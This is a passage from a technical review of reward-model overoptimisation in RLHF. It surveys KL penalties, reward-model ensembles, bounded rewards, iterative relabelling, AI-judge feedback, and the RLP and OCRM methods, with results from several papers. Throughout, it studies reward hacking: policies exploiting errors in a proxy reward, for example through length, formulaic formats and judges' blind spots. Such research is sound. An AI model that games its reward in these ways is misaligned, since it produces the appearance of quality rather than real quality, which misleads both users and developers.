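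The original DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the trained models diverged further from the reference model. With weak constraints, many runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated training on the same comparisons can't be the cause. The 1-billion-parameter models got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

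Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the hump shape than for either formula.

The cause is related but different, because the errors on unfamiliar answers arise in the policy itself. As Song and colleagues' example showed, the DPO loss can be just as low when the policy gives most of its probability to an answer that appears in no comparison. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a small artificial task with a single preference, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data while the preferred and rejected sequences both became less likely. Online DPO can correct this fault, but it then depends on the fixed reward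 model's scores.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits the policy's movement in every direction, including towards truly better answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At the same divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, but those trained with it had a higher proxy score. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

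A strong enough penalty can prevent the decline, but Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that PPO with a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. A penalty that is too weak can also hurt performance. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate.

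Early stopping requires knowing when quality has peaked, but the reward model's score doesn't show this because it keeps rising after the peak. Developers can judge samples from several saved versions of the policy and keep the best version, but this takes human effort or a second judge with errors of its own. Even with perfect timing, early stopping can't produce a better policy than the best one reached during training.

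### Ensembles and averaged reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and treats disagreement among them as a sign that a score may be wrong. Suppose four models correctly give a bad answer 1 point, a fifth wrongly gives it 6, and all five give a good answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5. Using each answer's lowest score instead puts the good answer ahead, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts the good answer ahead, because the bad answer's score falls to 0 and the good answer's stays at 1.5.

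Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped a quarter of its labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the lowest score and the variance penalty both prevented over-optimisation. With flipped labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 75% over a single reward model, but the plain mean still over-optimised. With PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, stopped it with no notable loss of performance.

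Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. The zero point of reward scores is arbitrary and can differ between models for each prompt, which makes the lowest or median score in an ensemble meaningless. Before combining their models, they therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. But all members shared some errors. For example, policies trained for helpfulness overused a formulaic answer format that every reward model scored highly.

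*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this limit mathematically. As an ensemble of reward models grows, their independent errors cancel out and the policy approaches the one that is best for their average reward. If the models share a bias, it remains in the average, and adding models brings the policy closer to the one that is best for that biased reward. The experiments by Coste and colleagues could easily miss a shared bias because the same gold model labelled the training data and judged the results.

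Ensembles also take more memory and computation (*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024). Pretraining several models so that their errors differ takes even more computation. A method called WARM averages the weights of several reward models into a single model, so only one has to be run. Because that model gives only one score, there is no disagreement between models to penalise.

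### Bounded and reshaped rewards

Another approach keeps the reward model but transforms its scores before they reach the policy. Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR):

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. A lead of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, a lead of 5 gives 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to overtake the reference answer and almost none to turn a lead of 5 into 10, a range in which high scores are more likely to be errors.

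The table compares PAR with other remedies when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model is trained with PPO for one pass through the prompts. It gives length-adjusted win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval, and scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model marks out of 10.

| Reward used in PPO | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
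| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Score from a weight-averaged reward model (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits rise with the average score, so the policy can keep raising its reward by pushing the average up. The table also understates how well ordinary PPO can do in careful hands, because it reports only results from the end of the run, after that policy had collapsed. An earlier checkpoint would have done better. With PAR, the reward levels off while the win rate is still high, so developers can use the plateau to decide when to stop training.

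Some of the benefit of compressing rewards probably comes from steadier training rather than from avoiding errors in the reward model. PPO's value model has to predict the reward, and very large rewards make that harder. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no value model. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would also undo much of the compression, because it enlarges small differences between rewards.

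PAR does not change the order of the answers to a prompt when it uses a single reference answer. If the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one, the policy still receives a higher reward for the bad one. Best-of-n training would select the same answers with the transformed scores as with the original ones.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Training can still be slow with a more accurate reward model, because accuracy measures only how many pairs the model orders correctly, not how far apart it scores them. Razin and colleagues show that this distance also matters, using reward variance, which they define as the variance of the scores among the policy's own answers to a prompt. If the likely answers all score 0.50, 0.51 or 0.52, the gradient is tiny even if the order is perfect. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the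 average reward variance at the start. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, using a public reward model as the ground truth. They trained proxy reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs sampled from the initial policy and answer pairs from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the ground-truth scores into a narrower range without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale.

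| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations rest on only six reward models, one of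 them deliberately built to be bad for training, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful.

High variance alone doesn't make a reward model effective. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise as much. The advantage of a less accurate model also fades as training continues. Accurate reward models reached a given true reward with less divergence from the initial policy, and in best-of-n sampling, where only the ranking of samples matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

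Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and the best of the four public reward models varied with the starting policy. A reward model that clearly separates an SFT model's answers may therefore give nearly equal scores to the answers of a policy trained from that SFT model. Progress would then slow even if the reward model still ranked the answers correctly.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on where the answers it scores come from. Of the five proxies, the one trained only on the dataset was the most accurate on the dataset's answers (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's (58.7%). A developer choosing among the five with a standard benchmark would have picked this one. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause over-optimisation.

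## Retraining the reward model with new labels on the policy's outputs

Ouyang and colleagues suggested the most direct remedy for a stale reward model, which is to keep retraining it as the policy changes. Labellers compare the current policy's answers, and developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons, usually together with the old ones, before training the policy further and repeating the cycle.

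In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly scored a rare bad answer 5 points above everything else. Hardly any pairs of SFT answers included it, but the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives it 69% of the time, so 43% of pairs sampled from that policy compare it with a different answer. The reward model's loss is 5.0 when a labeller picks the other answer and 0.007 when the labeller agrees with the scores, so retraining pushes the model strongly towards correcting the error.

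At β = 0.2, the policy gives the bad answer almost every time. Nearly every pair that labellers compare then consists of two bad answers, so their labels can't show that another kind of answer is better. New labels therefore help most if developers collect them while the policy's answers still vary, or also show labellers answers from other models.

### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

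Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a single PPO run of 2 million sampled answers. Each time, they started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Three quarters of the additional labels were due by the halfway point, and the program paused whenever the labellers fell behind.

For continuing stories in a given style, policies trained with fresh labels won about as often as policies trained only with labels on the original model's answers, with 5,000 labels each. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, labellers preferred the policy with fresh labels on 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. Extra data can't explain this gain, but chance might explain part of it. Training runs varied considerably, and on Reddit posts the 60,000-label policy beat a 30,000-label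 one only 40% of the time.

Running labelling, reward-model training and PPO at the same time was also difficult. A bug in the software for any of the three stopped the whole system, and the researchers often had to switch to fixed data to find it. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. They say this weak quality control is partly why they didn't notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences. They recommended working in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

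*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat assistant in batches, with roughly weekly updates over about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest 52-billion-parameter policies and made 22,000 comparisons of how helpful the answers were. The researchers already had 44,000 such comparisons of the initial model's answers and 52,000 of answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. In each round, they trained new reward models on the old and new comparisons, then trained new policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they gave the crowdworkers several versions at once.

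Bai and colleagues also ran a comparison with equal amounts of data. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This supports using answers from better models, but the mixture contained as much best-of-n data as data from trained policies, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. The researchers also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, in which case the later labels were more reliable.

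Meta collected labels on a much larger scale. According to *Llama 2*, its weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth, for a total of 1.4 million. Labellers wrote a prompt and compared answers from two versions of the model. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model with reinforcement learning. Before each new version, it gathered preferences on the latest models' answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of answers it wasn't trained on.

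The measured gains depend on the judge. According to Meta's own reward models, the third version beat ChatGPT on more than half of the prompts for both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 was less favourable, but still gave the final version a win rate above 60%. Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, judged 31.5% to be ties, and preferred ChatGPT in the remaining 32.5%. These results don't separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels, because Meta did not train a comparison model on an equal number of old labels.

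To check for over-optimisation, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on varied public data. These scores had not diverged from those of Meta's own reward models, and Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. However, Meta's reward models were also trained partly on the public data, so they could share errors with the general one.

### What to carry over between rounds

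*DeepSeekMath* tried an iterative form of GRPO that reuses old data, the existing reward model and the current policy in each new round. After a round of policy training, the researchers built a new training set for the reward model from the policy's samples and labelled them by checking the final answers instead of using human labels. They continued training the existing reward model on this set, mixed with 10% of historical data. The current policy then became the new reference model, and its training continued with the updated reward model's scores. They ran two rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, and most of the improvement came in the first.

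The paper gives no reason for replaying old data, but replay is a common protection against forgetting. Suppose the first round trains the reward model to give low scores to solutions that skip steps. The policy stops skipping steps, so the new data contains no such solutions to keep their scores low. Other updates to the network may raise those scores, and the policy could then go back to skipping steps. Including a small share of old examples continues to train the reward model to score these solutions low. Ziegler's and Bai's teams avoided the problem by training a new reward model on all the data each time, which takes more computation as the data grows.

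Replacing the reference model has a less obvious cost. Under the standard RLHF objective, the ideal policy after two rounds is

π₂(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y))/β)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores from the first and second reward models. The old scores still count in full. Take two equally good answers that are equally likely under the SFT model, and suppose r₁ overrates one of them by 3 points. With β = 1, the first round makes that answer 20 times as likely as the other. If r₂ correctly scores them the same, the odds stay at 20 to 1. If the second round uses the SFT model as its reference instead, r₁ drops out of the formula and the ideal odds return to even.

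Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices in a simulation. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds per method. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new proxy reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters on the results. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so it did little to limit over-optimisation.

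The researchers restarted the policy from the SFT model each round and compared three ways of handling the preference data: using all of it, using only the latest comparisons, and drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Using all the data gave the highest gold score, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The other two methods scored close to each other and still much higher than a single round. Beyond a divergence of about 200, first-round policies fell to negative gold scores, whereas fourth-round policies stayed positive with all three methods.

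The version that used only the latest data gives the clearest evidence that fresh labels help. Its reward model was trained on the same number of comparisons in the fourth round as in the first, so the gain can't come from a larger dataset. The further gain from keeping the data from every round may come largely from quantity. By the fourth round, that reward model had four times as much data, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of SFT answers, which would have separated the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more data.

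Combining reward models from different rounds helped less. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their weights was no better overall than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round the results were close to those from pooling the data.

Continuing from the previous policy did worst. These policies over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores staying at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had also made their answers less varied, so new scores had less to reinforce. A compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the last policy's weights before and after training. This improved steadily but did not match restarting from the SFT model, and it could not recover the runs that had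 over-optimised most.

Restarting discards everything the policy has learned, including real improvements, which the new run has to relearn from the reward model. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round whatever the researchers carried over, and in every round the proxy's scores again drifted away from the gold model's at high divergence. Human labellers are less consistent than a gold model, so the same number of human labels might achieve less.

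### Cost, delay and shrinking returns

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, calls repeated labelling effective but expensive and slow. Each round also tends to help less as the policy improves, because good answers are harder to tell apart. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues correctly predicted 74% of labellers' choices between the initial model's answers, 70% between best-of-n samples and 67% between answers from the weekly policies, although it had been trained on all three kinds.

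Meta's labellers showed the same trend. When they rated how strongly they preferred one answer to the other, they marked a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with their choice on 81% of helpfulness pairs with a significant difference but only 55% of pairs in that lowest category, barely better than guessing. A later batch can therefore improve the reward model less than an early one at the same cost per comparison. It may still be worth buying, since old comparisons contain little information about the new policy's particular mistakes.

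A policy can also over-optimise in a single run, long before the next weekly batch of labels arrives. Developers who restart from the SFT model lose only that run's computation, but if they continue from the damaged policy, the experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that new labels may come too late. Developers who plan to continue from the same policy should therefore stop each run early.

Relabelling is most worthwhile when the policy moves far from the answers in the original data, as in summarisation, and developers can afford two or three rounds. For a short run on a simple task, such as Ziegler's story continuations, the first set of labels may be enough. Some developers avoid the cost of labelling by using verifiable rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's reasons for training R1-Zero, a reasoning model, without a learned reward model. DeepSeek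 had found that learned reward models "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. It also rejected reward models that score individual steps, partly because they would need a retraining pipeline.

### Labels from AI judges

A language model can compare new answers at any time and for much less than human labelers charge. Using its judgments as training labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This removes most of the delay, but the policy then learns from another model's imitation of human judgment. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward inherits the judging model's blind spots, which a policy can learn to exploit.

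Self-rewarding training uses one model as both policy and judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, filtered to agree with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5 three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The resulting model wrote and scored the answers for the next round, so the judge changed along with the policy.

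| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Answer length relative to the first model | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on human data | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

GPT-4 judged the win rates without a correction for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain. Yuan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which answer, and preferred those from the later models. The model's agreement with human rankings was 65.1% before it trained on the 1,630 judging examples, so most of its improvement as a judge came from that human data. People also wrote the test answers, so the agreement figures don't show how accurately the model judged its own answers, which it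 trained on.

The gains were small in mathematics and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics. In its method, the model judges individual steps of a solution instead of the whole.

New labels from a judge can correct only the errors that the judge detects. If the policy and the judge share a factual error, the judge will give answers containing it high scores in every round, and training will make the error more common. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language-model judges can favour models similar to themselves, and a model judging its own answers is the extreme case.

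In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on tasks with known answers. A common form of self-reward gives 1 to every answer that matches the majority of the policy's samples and 0 to the rest. Suppose five of eight samples agree on a wrong answer, two are right and one is wrong in another way. The five wrong answers get 1 and the two right ones get 0, so seven of the eight rewards are incorrect. Training reinforces a mistake more often when the policy is more confident in it.

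In controlled tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues introduced errors into correct rewards. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. In self-rewarding runs, errors accumulated and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers. Using the model as a judge made the rewards depend less on the policy's confidence overall, but they could still depend strongly on it for wrong answers.

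One remedy was to pool the answers of several policies and use disagreement to catch confident mistakes. This improved results by 6.2% over the best self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with a checker. Pooling helps only where the policies make different mistakes, and counting matching answers works only for questions with a definite answer. Open-ended requests still require some human labels on the policy's latest answers to reveal mistakes that the judge and the policy share.

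## Retraining the reward model without new labels

Labels from people or AI judges cost money and take time. Several research groups have therefore tried to correct the reward model using data that training already produces, such as the policy's answers and the reward model's scores. RLP, by Lang and colleagues, was an early attempt.

### The objection from missing information

Without new labels, human preferences enter training only through the original comparisons. The policy's samples then depend on the reward model trained on those comparisons, the pretrained model and chance. New samples therefore show how the policy now behaves but give no further information about what people want. Wang and colleagues take a pessimistic view in their survey of reward hacking, writing that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

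Retraining can still help, because a reward model rarely extracts everything its comparisons contain, and it may fit them worst where they resemble the policy's current samples. A method can make better use of the existing comparisons or add information from another source, such as an answer checker. But the policy's samples alone can't reveal that labellers dislike something they have never seen.

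In the earlier example, the reward model scores a rare bad answer 5 points too high, so the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives that answer 69% of the time, up from 0.01% for the SFT model. New human labels would expose the error, so the example is a useful test of whether a method can find it without them.

### The five steps of RLP

The first three of RLP's five steps are ordinary RLHF, from human comparisons to a policy trained with PPO. In the fourth step, the policy answers unlabelled prompts, and the developer retrains the reward model on the human comparisons together with something derived from these answers. In the fifth, the developer runs PPO again from the SFT model, using the retrained reward model. Lang and colleagues justify the extra steps by pointing out that PPO makes answers longer. In AlpacaFarm, the training and test suite they used, the average length more than doubles,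 so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text it was trained on.

They propose two variants of the fourth step. Unsupervised multi-view learning (RLP-UML) creates no labels. It treats two of the policy's answers to one prompt as two views of the same thing. Small networks on top of the reward model's last layer turn each view into a normal distribution over a vector z, and training adds this loss:

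L_M = −I(z₁; z₂) + D_SKL( p(z|v₁) ‖ p(z|v₂) )

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two views, I is mutual information (how much one vector reveals about the other), and D_SKL is the KL divergence averaged over both directions. The mutual-information term favours vectors that keep what the two answers share, and the divergence term discourages details that appear in only one. This follows the information bottleneck principle that a good representation keeps what the task needs and drops the rest. The full loss is the usual preference loss on the human comparisons plus 0.5 · L_M.

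Lang and colleagues treat the shared content as relevant to the task and the rest as superficial. This seems doubtful for a reward model, which has to distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Two such answers share a topic, but if only one is correct, that difference would be treated as superficial. Training on the human comparisons counteracts this, so the reward model won't necessarily lose the distinction. In the test case, L_M would tend to narrow the undeserved 5-point gap, but it would also narrow deserved gaps.

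The second variant, synthetic preference generation (RLP-SPG), produces new labelled pairs. The policy generates 10 answers to each prompt. DeBERTa, a separate language model, then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. If the largest group holds at least half of the answers, the old reward model picks the highest-scoring answer in that group as the winner, and a random answer from outside the group becomes the loser. Otherwise the prompt yields no pair. The reward model then trains on both human and synthetic pairs. The method relies on self-consistency, the assumption that the answer a model gives most often is the most likely to be right.

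### One prompt through the clustering variant

Lang and colleagues list a request for synonyms of "tenacious" among the accepted prompts. The largest group contained 7 of the 10 answers. Suppose the answers and the old reward model's scores were as follows.

| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers | Old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent, determined | 7 | 1.4 at most |
| Stubborn, obstinate | 2 | 1.6 and 0.8 |
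| Brief, temporary | 1 | −0.5 |

Seven out of ten passes the threshold, so the answer that scored 1.4 wins. The loser is chosen at random from the other three. If it is "brief, temporary", the pair is ranked correctly, but the old reward model already gave the winner an 87% chance of being preferred, so the loss is only 0.14 and the model changes little. If the loser is the "stubborn" answer that scored 1.6, the old model gave the winner a 45% chance and the loss is 0.80. The synthetic pairs therefore change the reward model most where the vote and the old scores disagree. In this case the vote is no improvement on the old scores, since "stubborn" is an acceptable synonym.

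The vote makes things worse for the rare bad answer. If a policy gives this answer 69% of the time, about seven of its ten samples will usually fall in one group. For more than nine prompts in ten, that group would be the largest and pass the threshold, so the bad answer would be chosen as the winner over a good one. Retraining would then strengthen the error that human labels would remove.

### What Lang and colleagues found

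The trained models were 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, and the win rates are against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. LLMBar and Vicuna are two smaller sets of test instructions. People supplied both the training comparisons and the verdicts in the column for human judges, while language models supplied both in the other columns.

| Method | AlpacaFarm, simulated judges | AlpacaFarm, human judges | LLMBar | Vicuna |
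|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.7% | 44.3% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-n | 45.0% | 50.7% | 43.4% | 52.5% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| RLP-UML | 49.1% | 56.5% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| RLP-SPG | 50.2% | 57.4% | 50.5% | 62.5% |

Both variants beat PPO in every column, but the margins are small for the number of prompts. Vicuna has 80 prompts, so a 5-point lead is a difference of four prompts. AlpacaFarm has 805, and the difference between two independent win rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Judging both models on the same prompts normally reduces this noise, but the AlpacaFarm figures for PPO come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so different people may have judged PPO and RLP.

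Removing the divergence term lowered RLP-UML's result on AlpacaFarm from 49.1% to 48.1%, which kept more than half of its gain over PPO. An alternative loss that tied each vector to its own input did worse than PPO, at 44.4%.

For RLP-SPG, the researchers compared several ways of producing synthetic pairs and checked the labels against AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator.

| Source of the synthetic labels | Agreement with the annotator | AlpacaFarm win rate |
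|---|---|---|
| Two answers, with the policy as judge | 52% | 46.0% |
| Two answers, ranked by the old reward model | 56% | 48.9% |
| Ten answers, largest group wins, no threshold | 55% | 48.7% |
| Ten answers, largest group wins if it holds half | 59% | 50.2% |

Even the best labels are correct only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If their errors were random, they would average out, and the reward model could still learn to score the better sample higher, typically by about 0.36 points. Systematic errors would not average out.

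The most puzzling result is that labels from the old reward model's rankings account for 2.1 of RLP-SPG's 3.4-point gain over PPO, even though they add nothing to what that model had already learned. Training the reward model on its own rankings may make its scores more consistent on the policy's answers. Differences of 2 points could also just be noise in these runs.

The synthetic labels also favour longer responses. Winners averaged 510 characters and losers 449, which is another source of length bias in the reward model. When asked which drawers to have for clothes, the RLP-SPG policy listed ten, including one for cleaning supplies. Lang and colleagues present this answer as more comprehensive.

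The threshold also tends to exclude open-ended requests. When the policy was asked to describe the life and reign of Charles II, no two of its ten answers had the same meaning. A question about which fruit to add to a fruit salad had a share of 0.2, and a request for a five-word sentence about one's day had 0.4. The accepted prompts included requests to explain why the sky is blue (0.6) and to summarize a news article in 140 characters (0.9). Most synthetic pairs therefore come from prompts with a narrow range of good answers, but developers need a preference-trained reward model mainly for prompts with a wide range of good answers.

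### An independent test of RLP

Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for RLP, so they wrote their own version of RLP-SPG as a baseline for their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). They used a larger DeBERTa model and lowered the threshold to four answers out of ten, because this worked slightly better. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the training pairs and to compare the results with the reference answers in each dataset.

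| Task and policy | PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

RLP-SPG trailed PPO in three of the four settings. The Pythia summary figures are averages over three random seeds, and RLP-SPG's standard deviation was 9.7 points, so the gap there could easily be chance. The other settings had one run each. Conditions were also less favourable to RLP than in the original test. For summaries, RLP-SPG trained on 200,000 sampled answers and PPO on 300,000. The gold model had also labelled 278,496 pairs, about 28 times as many as Lang and colleagues had, and synthetic labels of doubtful accuracy add less to that much good data. Still, these results give no reason to expect RLP's gains to carry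 over to other tasks.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

OCRM invents no labels. To fit the reward model to the current policy's answers, Ackermann and colleagues retrain it on the old comparisons and give each one this weight in the loss:

w = [π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π_SFT(y_w|x) · π_SFT(y_l|x)]

The probability of a comparison is the probability of the prompt, times the probabilities of the two answers, times the probability that the labeller prefers y_w. Changing the policy changes only the probabilities of the answers, so the other factors cancel in the weight. The weighted loss averaged over pairs from the SFT model therefore equals the ordinary loss averaged over pairs from the current policy. With enough data, a reward model trained on the weighted loss approaches the best one available for the current policy.

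In the test case, a pair in which one answer is the rare bad one gets a weight of about 2,150, and a pair without it gets about 0.1. Among 10,000 comparisons, perhaps two include the bad answer, and those two would supply more than 80% of the total weight. Reweighting does address the objection, because the information comes from people and was already in the data. But the correction would depend on the judgment of two labellers, and reweighting couldn't provide it if no pair in the dataset included the bad answer.

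Longer answers make the weights even more extreme. If every token of a 53-token summary becomes 10% more likely, the summary's probability rises by a factor of about 156, and a pair of such summaries gets a weight of about 24,000. The paper's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so keeping the bound constant takes a number of comparisons that grows with the square of that weight. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights:

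w_flat = ( w / (0.9 + 0.1w) )^0.001

The fraction can't exceed 10, and 10 to the power of 0.001 is 1.0023. So no comparison can gain more than 0.23% in weight, though an unlikely one can lose more.

| Original weight | Flattened weight |
|---|---|
| 2,150 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 |
| e⁻⁵⁰ | 0.951 |
| e⁻¹⁵⁰ | 0.861 |

In the test case, the pairs that expose the error would count less than half a percent more than the others, instead of about 22,000 times as much. In real runs, many SFT answers become extremely unlikely under the trained policy, so the flattened weights may differ by several percent, which is still far from the correction in the proof. Ackermann and colleagues say the exponent roughly corresponds to a geometric mean over tokens for answers of 106 tokens. But a pair of such answers has 212 tokens, which would make the exponent 0.0047, nearly five times as large.

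The researchers also tried other exponents, without the cap. The win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. All four beat PPO, but there is no trend, and each comes from a single seed. They didn't test an exponent of 0, which would give every comparison a weight of exactly 1 and show whether the weighting has any effect.

### Where OCRM's gain comes from

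OCRM corrects the reward model in stages, although in theory it would need a new correction after every policy update. After 100,000 sampled answers, OCRM recomputes the weights, retrains the reward model and resets PPO's value model and optimiser. It also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. Shorter stages worked less well, possibly because each new value model starts out inaccurate. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight processors, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

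On summaries with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from PPO's 62.9% to 73.6%, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. OCRM also did better when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge (70.4% against 57.0%). The researchers then separated its parts in single runs:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the value model and optimiser | 60.0% |
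| PPO with a moving KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference without changing the reward model produced 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain. Moving the reference loosens the penalty because the scores from all the stages add up. If the scores are the same in all three stages, the effect is the same as dividing β by three. A smaller β did help ordinary PPO, but no setting the researchers tried matched OCRM.

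The other 4.2 points came with the retrained reward model, but the weighting may not have caused them. As in an ensemble, a second reward model trained on the same comparisons may not share all the errors that the policy has learned to exploit in the first. Because the weights are so close to 1, this explanation is at least as plausible as the paper's.

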